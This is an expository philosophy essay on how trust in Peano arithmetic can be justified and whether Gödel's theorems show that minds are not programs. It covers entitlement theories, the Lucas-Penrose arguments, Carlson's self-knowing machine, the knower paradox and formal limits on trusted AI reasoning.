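Mathematicians can prove in a few lines that Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound, by induction on the length of proofs, but this argument could not persuade anyone who doubted PA. It assumes that PA's axioms are true, and it applies induction to a claim about arithmetical truth, which PA's language cannot express. Gentzen's consistency proof also goes beyond PA, and defending its form of induction in set theory would only move the doubt to set theory.

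In his part of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), the philosopher Crispin Wright illustrates the difficulty with the example of someone who measures the edge of a desk as 1.75 metres. The measurement is no better as evidence than their independent grounds for thinking that the tape was accurate and that they read it properly. Proofs have the same limitation. In *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement* (2012), Wright notes that philosophers used to assume that a valid argument always passes the support for its premises on to its conclusion, but that many now reject this. The short proof that PA is sound is valid, but it gives no new support to someone who accepts its premises because they already trust PA.

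A chain of justifications must therefore go on forever, stop at something unproved, or return to where it began. Most philosophers who discuss the problem look for an unproved starting point that is reasonable to accept, though some defend some form of circular justification.

### Ada and Bruno

Trust in a method is reliable if the method generally leads to truths. Whether a person is entitled to that trust is a different question, which depends on whether they do anything wrong, as a reasoner, by relying on the method. Someone who reads the time from a clock that has worked for years is entitled to believe the clock, even if it stopped last night.

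An example with two imaginary reasoners can test theories of trust on both questions. Ada accepts PA. Bruno accepts PA plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent, which seems to him as obvious as the other axioms. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, Bruno's added axiom is false and his system is unsound. Ada and Bruno agree on every finite calculation, and each trusts their own system completely.

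Bruno will never derive a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent with the added false axiom that ZFC is inconsistent, just as PA does with the corresponding axiom. This enlarged set theory proves that all of Bruno's axioms, and hence all of his system's theorems, are true. He can therefore add the reflection schema for his own system and remain consistent.

Trusting an unsound system can lead to a contradiction, though it does not in Bruno's case. Suppose his extra axiom had instead been that some Goodstein sequence never reaches 0. PA does not refute this, so the system would be consistent. But if Bruno expressed his trust in it as uniform reflection, he could prove Goodstein's theorem, which contradicts the axiom.

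### Intuition as evidence

Gödel thought that mathematical intuition gives people evidence for the axioms, much as eyesight gives them evidence for physics. Ash and Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, find the more promising form of this idea in Russell. He had hoped to derive mathematics from laws that nobody could doubt, but after his paradox he needed axioms that hardly anyone considered self-evident. In 1907 he wrote that we believe the axioms "because we can see that their consequences are true", and Gödel endorsed this view in 1944. On this view, axioms are like laws of nature, and intuitions about particular cases are like the observations that those laws have to fit.

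Ash and Clarke-Doane's example is the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each. It implies that if two sets differ in size, one is larger, which seems right. It also implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. A mathematician who compares these results may reject the axiom, weaken it, or revise their intuitions about space.

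This is a good description of how people argue for axioms, and it supports PA, whose consequences include all the ordinary sums. But the philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected in 1973 that nobody had explained how we know the clearer propositions against which we test the axioms. We see a sheet of paper because light travels from it to our eyes, and evolution helps explain why human eyesight is mostly accurate. Numbers do not reflect light. It mattered to our ancestors that one lion on the left and a different one on the right made two lions, but that fact can be stated with "there is", "not" and "the same as", without mentioning numbers as objects. Whether 1 + 1 = 2 is true of numbers does not seem to have mattered to them. Ash and Clarke-Doane conclude that the analogy with observation may explain how mathematical beliefs are justified, but not why they are reliable.

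Ash and Clarke-Doane also doubt that intuitions can play the role of observations. Physicists who disagree about whether dark matter exists can agree on what their instruments show, whereas people who study the foundations of mathematics disagree about the intuitions themselves. Nelson distrusted induction, for example, and the mathematician Doron Zeilberger denies that every integer has a successor. A colour-blind scientist accepts that she is colour-blind, but no test like the one for colour blindness shows which side of a dispute about the axiom of choice has defective intuition. Ash and Clarke-Doane think a majority vote would not settle the dispute, because mathematicians' attitudes often seem to depend on where they studied and with whom.

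Much of this disagreement concerns set theory, and very few mathematicians doubt PA. But Benacerraf's objection also applies to PA, as Bruno's case illustrates. His extra axiom seems true to him, and his system gives the right answer to every sum, so he has the same kind of evidence as Ada. He would have to reconsider if the axioms of ZFC also came to seem true to him, since they cannot all be true if ZFC is inconsistent. Otherwise, Gödel's account could distinguish him from Ada only with a theory of how intuition works that showed his had gone wrong. Nobody has such a theory for mathematical intuition, as opticians do for eyesight.

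### The long absence of contradictions

A plainer reason to trust PA is that people have used its axioms since the nineteenth century without finding a contradiction. Nelson looked hard for one, but his proof failed. This evidence does not depend on how obvious the axioms seem, so people with different intuitions can use it.

The strength of the record as evidence depends on where a contradiction would be likely to appear. Frege published the first volume of his system in 1893, and nine years passed before Russell wrote to him about the contradiction in it, although deriving it takes only a few lines. The proofs people have written are also a tiny and unrepresentative sample of all possible proofs. In number theory, a standard formula overestimates the number of primes up to x for every sizeable x that anyone has checked directly, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it underestimates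 the number for some larger x. Similarly, the shortest proof of a contradiction in PA, if there is one, could be too long for anyone to find.

Even a perfect record would be evidence only of consistency, and Bruno's system is consistent, so it will go on producing theorems without a contradiction for as long as Ada's does. Induction can still count against him, because mathematicians have worked in ZFC for about a century without finding the contradiction that would exist if his axiom were true. He could learn this without giving up any part of his system. But this evidence comes from the record of ZFC, and we would have none like it against a false axiom about something nobody had investigated.

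The inductive argument also depends on a principle it does not support. David Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Wright explains that such an inference is reasonable only if nature is full of regularities, and that the only apparent reason to believe this is that nature has been regular so far. A person who trusts PA because of its record is therefore relying on induction from experience (not mathematical induction), and has no proof that such induction is reliable either.

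### Burge on memory and reason

Some philosophers respond that people can have a right to rely on their faculties without evidence that the faculties work. Tyler Burge called this right entitlement. He distinguished it from justification in a 1993 paper, "Content Preservation", as Graham and Pedersen report in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*. In Burge's usage, a justification consists of reasons available to the person, while someone can have an entitlement without being able to explain it or even knowing they have it.

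Burge's best argument is about long proofs. A mathematician at line 200 relies on remembering that they established line 3. If "my memory is reliable" were a premise, every long proof would be partly an argument about the mathematician's brain. Burge holds that memory keeps the earlier result available without adding a premise. The mathematician may rely on their memory unless there is reason to doubt it, and the same is true of their ability to reason.

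This is consistent with Löb's theorem, since Ada can prove theorems in PA without assuming that PA is sound. But she also believes that the theorems of PA she has not seen are true. Her right to use each step as she takes it does not obviously justify that general belief.

Burge's account can distinguish Ada from Bruno because he ties entitlement to reliability. In his theory of perception, people are entitled to believe their eyes partly because eyesight is reliable in normal conditions. If Ada's grasp of the axioms comes from a reliable capacity and Bruno's extra axiom does not, she is entitled to her axioms but he is not entitled to his extra one, even if neither of them can detect the difference. The account depends on intuition about numbers being reliable, so it still faces Benacerraf's challenge.

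### Wright's entitlement without evidence

Wright uses "entitlement" differently, to mean a kind of warrant that needs no evidence. He calls a proposition a cornerstone of an area of thought if nobody could rationally claim warrant for any belief in that area without having warrant for the proposition. "There is a material world" is a cornerstone for beliefs about desks and trees. "PA is sound" has a similar role for someone who relies on whatever PA proves. Sceptics argue that any evidence for a cornerstone already presupposes it. Wright replies that even if they are right, they have shown only that nobody can acquire evidence for it. Accepting it could still be rational if there is such a thing as warrant without evidence.

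One kind comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's treatment of induction. Wright imagines Robinson Crusoe starving on an island where the only possible food is an unfamiliar fruit. Crusoe has no evidence that the fruit is edible, but eating it is the best policy, since he will starve otherwise. Similarly, if nature is regular, induction will find the regularities, and if it isn't, no other method will do better.

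The argument is much weaker for PA. If PA were unsound, a mathematician who had kept to a weaker system might have avoided PA's false theorems, so accepting PA could turn out worse than the alternatives. Bruno also has an obvious alternative, which is to drop his extra axiom.

Wright also describes a kind of entitlement to the presuppositions of an inquiry. *Hypatia's silence* (Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai 2021) quotes his two conditions: there must be no sufficient reason to believe that the presupposition is untrue, and any attempt to justify it must involve further presuppositions that are no more secure. The soundness of PA meets both. Bruno's axiom appears to fail the second, because a contradiction in ZFC would be a finite proof that anyone could check. Such a proof would be solid evidence for his axiom, but he has no such evidence.

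Frege is harder to exclude. Before Russell's letter, he had no sufficient reason to think Law V untrue, and he could hardly have justified it from anything more secure. He therefore seems to have been as entitled to his inconsistent system as Ada is to PA, and to have lost that entitlement only when the letter arrived. Wright's *Abstraction and Epistemic Entitlement* concerns a close relative of Law V, Hume's Principle, which says that two concepts apply to equally many things exactly when those things can be paired off without remainder. Logicians can derive arithmetic from Hume's Principle and believe the principle is consistent. In 1893, when Frege published his first volume, nobody could have told which of the two principles was safe by checking whether they had evidence against either.

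Wright grants for the sake of argument that rational belief needs evidence. He claims only that entitlement permits people to *accept* a cornerstone, which means roughly that they reason and act as they would if they believed it. A person who accepted induction on Reichenbach's grounds could still be thoroughly pessimistic about it. Mathematicians go further than accepting PA in this sense, since they believe that it is sound.

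Pedersen (2009), in *Entitlement, value and rationality*, raises the same point, asking whether a warrant that gives no reason to think something true has anything to do with knowledge. Wright himself raised the leaching problem, that beliefs that rest on a mere entitlement may be no more secure than what supports them, and *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* argues that it remains unsolved. *On Epistemic Alchemy* raises the opposite worry, that an entitlement turns into a justification too easily. Ada could accept without evidence that PA is sound, conclude that each theorem she proves is true, and then cite this long list of truths as evidence that PA is sound, and Bruno could do the same.

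### Boghossian on blind reasoning

Even a person who had a proof that their reasoning was sound would need to draw conclusions from it. Lewis Carroll illustrated this difficulty in an 1895 story in which Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion that follows from premises it has already granted. The Tortoise asks him to add a further premise, that the conclusion follows from the others. It grants this too, then asks for another premise stating that the conclusion follows from the enlarged list, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner has to make the inference without first justifying it.

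Paul Boghossian argues that such reasoning can be blind yet blameless. Fischer and colleagues illustrate his view with Antigone, who knows some proposition P and infers "P or Q". She has no training in logic and lacks the concepts to defend the rule, yet it would be absurd to deny that she knows the conclusion. Boghossian explains this by arguing that nobody could have a concept such as "or" or "if" without being disposed to use certain rules, so people who follow these rules do nothing wrong.

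The explanation must exclude bad rules. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", for which one may infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". Anyone who followed both rules could prove any statement, so defining a word by these rules does not justify following them. Timothy Williamson objected more generally that a person can understand the concept involved in any logical rule and still reject the rule. Fischer and colleagues agree with him.

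On Boghossian's view, Bruno is as entitled as Ada to the logic they share. But he cannot defend his extra axiom in the same way, because Ada understands it and does not accept it. Ada might defend mathematical induction as part of what "natural number" means, but if Williamson is right, that defence fails too, because Nelson understood the natural numbers and rejected unrestricted induction.

### Are people entitled to reflection?

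Fischer and colleagues apply Wright's idea to reflection principles. Their claim is weaker than the implicit commitment thesis. They argue that someone who is justified in accepting a system is entitled, though not obliged, to add reflection without further argument, and that the stronger system is then justified too. Unlike a new axiom about infinite sets, reflection needs no new reasons in their view, because it only makes explicit a trust the person already had and is exactly as safe as the system itself.

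Hypatia, an imaginary mathematician, starts from an arithmetic much weaker than PA. She adds a word "true" with rules that let her pass freely between a sentence and the claim that it is true. To avoid the liar paradox, she has to use a weaker logic for sentences about truth. One round of reflection gives her mathematical induction for every property she can express, including truth. A second round takes her beyond PA. She may keep reflecting along any ordering she can already recognise as having no infinite descent, which keeps her away from contrived notations like Turing's. She ends with predicative analysis, a substantial theory of sets of numbers in which the definition of a set may not refer to a totality that includes that set.

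Fischer and colleagues do not think that stipulating a rule is enough to entitle a person to it. Let M be a very strong statement of arithmetic, for instance that ZFC with a powerful extra axiom is consistent. Someone could introduce the word "true" with the stipulation that either M holds or mathematical induction fails for "true". This stipulation alone has no new consequences about numbers. But a person who also accepts induction for "true" can derive M without having done anything to justify it.

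Hypatia's steps keep a sound system sound but do not repair an unsound one. Bruno could take corresponding steps from his own system and still have his false axiom at the end. The account distinguishes Hypatia from Bruno only if something else has already shown that she was justified at the start and he was not. Fischer and colleagues state their conclusions on the condition that "all is well", and in a note they leave misplaced trust, such as Bruno's, for later work.

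### Examining one's mind with one's own mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, defended a kind of loop in reasoning in two essays from July 2008. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he asks why he expects the future to resemble the past, and answers that this expectation has worked before, which he admits is a loop. But he distinguishes between exempting an assumption from scrutiny and continuing to scrutinise it with the only mind one has. There is no neutral standpoint to use instead, because even trusting a computer program would be his own decision.

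One objection is that any set of beliefs could approve of itself in this way. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who expect that whatever has happened often will stop happening. When someone asks why they keep using a rule that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before. Their position is as coherent as his own. He also imagines a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams.

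He replies that self-examination has to include a plausible story of how a mind came to be right. Nobody could learn the mass of an atom by writing on paper in a closed room, but natural selection would have quickly eliminated creatures who always expected the opposite of what experience suggested. In *My Kind of Reflection*, he adds that coherence does not guarantee trustworthiness. Someone who invents a map of a city and copies it four times has five maps that agree and are all wrong. He holds that one examines one's principles to improve them, and he had in mind an AI program deciding whether to rewrite its own code for induction.

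The evolutionary story works better for induction than for arithmetic. It explains why people might be good at predicting their surroundings and perhaps at counting lions. But, as Ash and Clarke-Doane argue, it doesn't explain why people should be right about numbers themselves, let alone about all the theorems of PA.

Yudkowsky's method can still expose Bruno's error if Bruno can draw on more than his axioms. He will find nothing wrong with his system by using only that system to examine it. But if he also asks how he came to believe that ZFC is inconsistent, he will find that nobody ever showed him a contradiction, that experts have long failed to find one, and that he cannot explain how his sense of obviousness could have detected it. Ada cannot fully explain her intuitions about numbers either, but she does not face the same evidence against them. If Bruno's whole mind were the formal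 system, he could not ask these questions. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not formalised the difference between his kind of loop and ordinary circular logic.

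## Does this trust show that the mind is not a program?

Bruno could find his mistake only because there was more to his mind than the formal system he accepted. Some philosophers think Gödel's theorems prove that every human mind goes beyond every formal system. They reject mechanism, the thesis that some computer program could do everything a human mind can do, including mathematics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if they were right, the human mind would not be a computer, and nobody could build a machine with all of its abilities, even in principle.

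The argument draws on self-trust. Mathematicians believe that their own methods are sound, and a consistent formal system cannot prove even its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, gave the best-known version:

1. A machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and of initial assumptions. We can write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, whose theorems are the statements the machine can produce as true.
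2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence G that it does not prove.
3. So the machine cannot produce G as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
6. The same holds for any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person could beat only one machine at a time in this way. Lucas replied that one at a time is enough, because a mechanist has to name a particular machine that can do everything a mind can do, and Lucas then only has to find something that machine cannot do.

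The mechanist could add G to the machine's axioms, but the new machine would have a Gödel sentence of its own. The mechanist could also build in a procedure for adding such sentences one after another. Lucas thought that a mind could still see the truth of a sentence this machine could not prove, because the mind could take the procedure into account. The results on repeated reflection make this doubtful. To keep outdoing such machines, a mind has to recognise that more and more complicated programs name ordinals, and nobody has shown that people can always do so.

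### What a person can see about a machine

The main weakness is in step 4. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can prove only that if the machine is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove this too, just as PA proves ¬□⊥ → G. To assert G itself, the person must also know that the machine is consistent.

Most people would grant that we can tell Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. But a machine that matched a human mind might be as complicated as a brain. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sees no reason to believe that people could tell whether such a system was consistent.

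Lucas knew about this difficulty and admitted that there is no absolute proof of the machine's consistency. He answered that people can reasonably assert their own consistency, and therefore the consistency of a machine equivalent to them. He regarded their contradictions as occasional malfunctions, because people withdraw one of the conflicting statements when they notice and are not prepared to say just anything, whereas an inconsistent system proves every sentence.

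This describes how people intend to reason. Frege also intended to be consistent, but his system was not. Lucas himself discusses early set theory, and says that mathematicians would rebuild arithmetic if it turned out to be inconsistent. They surely would, but people can be resolved to correct their beliefs without knowing that those beliefs are consistent.

Even someone who knew they were consistent would also need to know that the machine was equivalent to them. In 1967 Paul Benacerraf argued that Gödel's theorems leave open the possibility that a person is a machine but cannot find out which one.

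### Gödel's own conclusion

In his 1951 lecture, Gödel claimed less than Lucas later did. He concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof can settle.

Suppose that every statement of arithmetic people could prove in principle, with unlimited time and paper, is true. If no program can list exactly these statements, the mind surpasses every machine. If some program can list exactly these statements, they are the theorems of a sound formal system. By the first incompleteness theorem, this system neither proves nor refutes its own Gödel sentence, so people could never prove or refute it either.

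This argument works as long as whatever people can prove is true, even if nobody knows which program the mind is or that the program is consistent. Gödel favoured the first alternative but did not think his theorems established it. The two alternatives can both be true.

The argument assumes there is a definite set of statements that people could prove in principle. Real mathematicians forget things, make mistakes and die, so this set is an idealisation. It is hard to say exactly which human limits to ignore, for instance whether to assume that people can keep adopting new axioms for ever.

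### Penrose's argument

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended the stronger conclusion in two books. In the second, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he first argued that people could check the soundness of any system F that captured their reasoning, because they would find its axioms true and its rules valid. Chalmers replied that F might be a simulation of a whole brain. The simulation would have an equivalent list of axioms and rules, but the rules might be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

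The same book contains a better argument, which does not require anyone to examine F and which Penrose (1996) restated in a reply to his critics. In it, "I am F" is short for the claim that F captures every method of mathematical proof available to people.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On our supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
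3. By Gödel's theorem, the Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. I have now established that if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. If I am F, then F proves whatever I can establish, including this conditional. Since F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, F′ proves its own Gödel sentence.
6. This contradicts step 3, so I am not F.

Chalmers thought this version avoided the obvious flaws of earlier ones. But he and McCullough (1995, *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*) traced the contradiction to step 2, where Penrose assumes he knows that his own methods are sound.

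Chalmers showed that certainty of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even without the supposition that one is a formal system. Let Bφ mean "I believe φ", where the belief is one the reasoner regards as beyond doubt. Assume that the reasoner knows PA and that B satisfies Löb's derivability conditions, with "I believe" in place of "PA proves". So if the reasoner can assert φ, it can assert Bφ. It can also assert that its beliefs are closed under simple inference, and that it believes that it believes whatever it believes. Now add that it can assert ¬B⊥, that it does not believe a contradiction. It can then assert each of these lines:

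1. G ↔ ¬BG. (The diagonal lemma.)
2. BG → B¬BG. (Line 1 and the first two conditions.)
3. BG → BBG. (The third condition.)
4. BG → B⊥. (Lines 2 and 3.)
5. ¬BG. (Line 4 and ¬B⊥.)
6. G. (Lines 1 and 5.)
7. BG. (Line 6 and the first condition, contradicting line 5.)

This is essentially the proof of Gödel's second theorem, and it does not assume that a program could list the reasoner's beliefs. McCullough gives the example of a theory whose axioms are those of ZFC together with every true statement of arithmetic. No program can list this theory, but it can still express what it proves, and if it is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. So surpassing every program would not entitle a mind to be certain of itself. McCullough concluded that if Penrose's reasoning worked, it would rule out any mathematical description of the mind, not only a program.

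Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only for a reasoner that may hold beliefs about anything. He restricted his argument to what he calls P-sentences, which state that a particular computation never halts. (Goldbach's conjecture is equivalent to one.) He imagined a reasoner that asserts all the true P-sentences and nothing else. It may privately reflect that all its assertions are true, but that thought is not a P-sentence, so the reasoner does not assert it and the derivation above cannot start.

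This reply shows that a reasoner can consistently trust itself about a limited class of statements. But Penrose's argument does not seem to stay within that class. F′ proves a P-sentence S exactly when F proves "if I am F, then S", and this conditional is not a P-sentence. So to know that F′ is right about P-sentences, Penrose has to trust F about other statements too.

Stewart Shapiro raised a more general objection in 2003, that Penrose's argument seems to use notions of truth and knowability that apply without restriction, even to statements about truth and knowability. If so, its premises are inconsistent. The usual restrictions on these notions either break the reasoning or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject. In 2018 Peter Koellner examined formal theories in which truth and provability apply to statements about themselves. He found that one natural theory of this kind proves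 Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument fails in it. Per Lindström also judged the argument inconclusive, but wrote in 2006 that it was less clear exactly why it fails. These critics identify slightly different faults, but none of them needs to show that people are programs to reject the argument.

### Machines that may be wrong

Lucas and Penrose compare the mind with a machine that never retracts anything. In a 1947 lecture Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the relevant theorems do not limit a machine that makes no claim to be infallible.

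A simple program illustrates his point. Given any computation, it first answers "this never halts" and then runs the computation. If the computation halts, the program changes its answer. It changes each answer at most once and always ends up with the right one, though it never indicates that an answer is final. By Gödel's theorem, no sound formal system proves all the P-sentences that this program ends up accepting. The program also ends up with the right answer about whether each formal system is consistent. Its final answers match those of the reasoner Penrose imagined. Putnam and E. Mark Gold developed the theory of such trial-and-error programs in 1965.

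Lucas had considered a similar idea from the logician Hartley Rogers, who suggested a machine that adopts an unproved statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as an axiom and drops it if it leads to a contradiction. Lucas answered that Gödel's method applies to any machine that follows definite rules. But the method needs a list of the machine's theorems, and there may be no program that can list the statements such a machine keeps permanently.

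McCullough's version of the theorem applies to the statements the machine settles on, since it requires only a formula that defines them. If they are all true, there is another truth that the machine never settles on. But to see that it is true, a person would have to know that the machine never settles on anything false, which is even harder to establish for a complicated machine than consistency.

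Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas imagined a machine that kept its inconsistent axioms but rejected the longer of the two proofs whenever it proved both a statement and its negation. He called this irrational, because the machine would accept a rule of inference on one occasion and refuse it on another. This is a fair objection to that particular machine, but Frege's readers had no general rule for handling contradictions, and they went on doing arithmetic without believing that 0 = 1.

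### What a program can know about itself

Logicians have also asked how much a program could know about itself without contradiction. William Reinhardt's answer uses the language of PA with an added symbol K, where Kφ means "I know φ". The standard axioms for K, as Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, gives them, are roughly these:

- The reasoner knows every logical truth.
- If it knows φ → ψ and knows φ, it knows ψ.
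- If it knows φ, then φ is true.
- If it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ.
- It knows the axioms of PA, with induction extended to statements that contain K.
- It knows all of the axioms above.

The third axiom and the last together amount to self-trust. For every statement φ, the reasoner knows that if it knows φ, then φ is true.

Reinhardt proved that a reasoner of this kind cannot know which program it is. Suppose the reasoner knows that program e lists exactly the programs it knows never halt. Let d be a program that runs e and halts as soon as d itself appears on the list. The reasoner can argue that if d appeared on the list, d would never halt, because the list contains only programs known never to halt. But d halts if it appears on the list, so it cannot appear there and therefore never halts. The reasoner has now proved that d never halts, so it knows this, and d must be on the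 list, which is a contradiction.

Reinhardt conjectured that the reasoner could still know that it is *some* program. In symbols, this is the statement

K ∃e ∀x (Kφ ↔ x ∈ Wₑ)

where Wₑ is the set of numbers that program e lists. For each property φ, the reasoner knows that some program lists exactly the numbers which it knows to have that property. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that this is consistent with the axioms for K.

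Carlson proved that the axioms are not only consistent but true when K is read as the knowledge of a particular machine. This machine knows exactly what follows from all the axioms, including the statement about being some program. The hard part is showing that whatever the machine knows is true, because this is itself one of the axioms, and the machine's knowledge includes everything that follows from it.

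Carlson avoided the circle by dividing knowledge into stages. In *Fast-collapsing theories*, Alexander (2013) describes each stage as what the reasoner knows by a given time, with the times numbered by ordinals. Claims about knowledge at one time can then build on claims about earlier times. Carlson showed that at certain points the later stages add nothing new about the earlier ones, which allowed him to merge all the stages into a single K. His proof uses transfinite induction up to ε₀·ω. Alexander used more elementary methods, with induction only up to ω·ω, to prove a weaker result in which the reasoner knows less about how the things it knows are connected.

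Alexander also proved a converse. He constructed a truthful machine that knows its own code but does not know that everything it knows is true. Its axioms include the statement that what it knows is the output of the program with a particular number. He used a method related to the diagonal lemma to choose a number that makes this statement true. A truthful machine can therefore know that it is truthful and that it is some program, or know which program it is, but not both.

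A machine can know every instance of "if I know φ, then φ is true" and also know that it is a machine. This is a much more exact version of Benacerraf's point, and it counts strongly against any argument from self-trust alone that the mind is not a program.

Carlson's theorem depends on how his language expresses knowledge. The knowledge operator K attaches directly to a statement, as "not" does, and not to the statement's code number. The diagonal lemma therefore gives no sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", and the reasoner cannot say in one sentence that a program lists everything the reasoner knows. Penrose's argument needs a language that can say more about one's own knowledge.

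### The knower paradox

In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), Schwarz argued that this freedom is the problem, and that it is unclear whether we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge, even before we compare minds with machines.

He starts from the knower paradox, which comes from work by Richard Montague and David Kaplan around 1960. Here K applies to the code numbers of sentences. We add to PA every sentence of the form K(φ) → φ, since nobody can know something false. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence G for which the enlarged system proves G ↔ ¬K(G). If I know G, then G is true, which means I do not know G. This is a contradiction, so I do not know G, and G is therefore true.

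We have derived G from the axioms of PA and one instance of the principle that knowledge is true. I seem to know these premises, so I should come to know G by working through the proof. But the same proof shows that I do not know G.

The argument does not depend on my being a program. Schwarz thinks the easiest way to resist it is to deny that working through this proof gives knowledge of its conclusion. But Lucas relied on the assumption that working through a proof gives such knowledge when he claimed that people come to know a Gödel sentence by following Gödel's proof.

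A commenter on the post suggested that the paradox has little to do with knowledge. If "I know φ" is replaced with "φ is true and the sky is blue", which also implies φ, the same reasoning proves the corresponding sentence G. It also proves that G and "the sky is blue" are not both true. Since G has been proved, it seems to follow that the sky is not blue. This looks like a version of the liar paradox. Schwarz accepted that a predicate that implies truth is likely to cause trouble, so he also wanted a paradox about belief.

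For this second derivation, suppose that a program could list a person's mathematical beliefs and that these beliefs are consistent with PA. Let BC(φ) mean that φ follows in PA from things the person believes. The consequences of the person's beliefs then form a consistent formal system that extends PA, and BC satisfies the derivability conditions for it. By Löb's theorem, this system contains BC(φ) → φ only if it already contains φ. It therefore does not contain ¬BC(0 = 1), the statement that the beliefs are consistent. Since the system contains all of the person's beliefs, Schwarz inferred that such a person cannot consistently believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent.

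He suggested that the same result holds for a person whose beliefs no program could list, as long as whenever they believe something, they believe that they believe it. He concluded that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, as many think our concept of truth is, and that no serious philosophical argument should rely on them.

In April 2026 another comment pointed out a gap in the derivation, which shows only that a person does not believe one particular formula, ¬BC(0 = 1). The person could still believe "my mathematical beliefs are consistent". For example, someone whose only mathematical belief was 0 = 0 could think that their beliefs were consistent without having any opinion about the formula. The formula might also be far too long for anyone to believe. If it defines a person's beliefs by listing the beliefs' code numbers, its own code number is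 larger than any on the list, so it cannot be one of the listed beliefs.

Schwarz conceded the gap but still suspected a real paradox. He found it odd in itself that even the *consequences* of a person's beliefs cannot include the formula.

Even if the mind is a program, people can trust "my beliefs" under that description and have no opinion about a formula that picks out the same beliefs through the program. Löb's theorem would apply to their trust only if they recognised that the two pick out the same beliefs, which requires knowing which program they are.

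### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use the same mathematics to compare people with AI systems. Their result depends on strict definitions, under which an AI system receives an instance of a task and either answers it or abstains.

- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. If it uses randomness, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be right.
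- A group of people *trusts* the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- The system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has some chance of solving it too.

According to the theorem, no system that is both accurate and trusted has human-level reasoning. The main example is deciding whether a program halts on every input.

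Let A be the AI system. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program D that takes a program P and a record T as inputs. D checks whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and concluding that P always halts. If it isn't, D stops; otherwise, D runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns something different from P's result.

If A is accurate, D always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly found that P always halts. But A can never conclude that D always halts. If it did, we could give D its own code and the record of A reaching that conclusion as inputs, and D would have to return something different from what it returns. People who assume that A is accurate can therefore prove that D always halts, while A has to abstain.

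The result also has versions for planning and for finding a route through a network. Another version replaces accuracy with the looser requirement that the system's stated probability that a program halts be within 0.25 of the true one. If such a system always finishes its calculations, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which the system always abstains.

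The human proof assumes that A is accurate. Without that assumption, people can prove only that if A is accurate, then D always halts, and A may be able to prove this too. Under the definitions, the assumption counts as something humans can prove, but A has no way to use it. Putnam made the same objection to Lucas. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim to have shown that people surpass every machine, and they distinguish their aim from that of Lucas and Penrose.

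The theorem also has little bearing on the AI systems that people use. These systems make mistakes, so they are not accurate in the required sense, and neither are mathematicians. The examples are contrived programs that refer to the system's own code, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could fail on them and still solve a vast number of interesting problems. If mechanism is true, one could also construct such a program for a human expert, so an accurate expert whom others trusted would fail the definition of human-level reasoning too.

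### If people can do it, could a program?

McCullough describes an experiment that puts a person in the machine's position. Scientists implant probes in someone's brain to read their beliefs directly. A "yes" light flashes when the person believes the answer to a question is yes, and a "no" light flashes when they believe it is no. The scientists ask, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the person believes it will, only the "yes" light flashes, so they are wrong. If they believe it won't, the "no" light flashes, so they are also wrong.

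A person with no false beliefs therefore has no belief about the answer, and the correct answer is no. Everyone else in the room can see this. The person could work it out too if they were certain that none of their beliefs were false, but believing the answer would make it wrong, so thinking harder would not help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this question for programs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered a program deciding whether to build a successor that, like itself, acts on what it proves. To approve the successor, the program would ideally prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it cannot do this in general if both use the same formal system. People seem to manage similar decisions, for example when they rely on what they will conclude tomorrow. According to the parity argument, if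 people are computable, a program could use any method they use to get round the difficulty.

The argument assumes mechanism, so it cannot refute Lucas or Penrose. It does answer a mechanist who thinks that the difficulty affects only machines. A program could take its own code as F, go through the six steps of Penrose's argument and conclude that it is not F. That conclusion would be false, so a mechanist has good reason to doubt the steps when a person goes through them.

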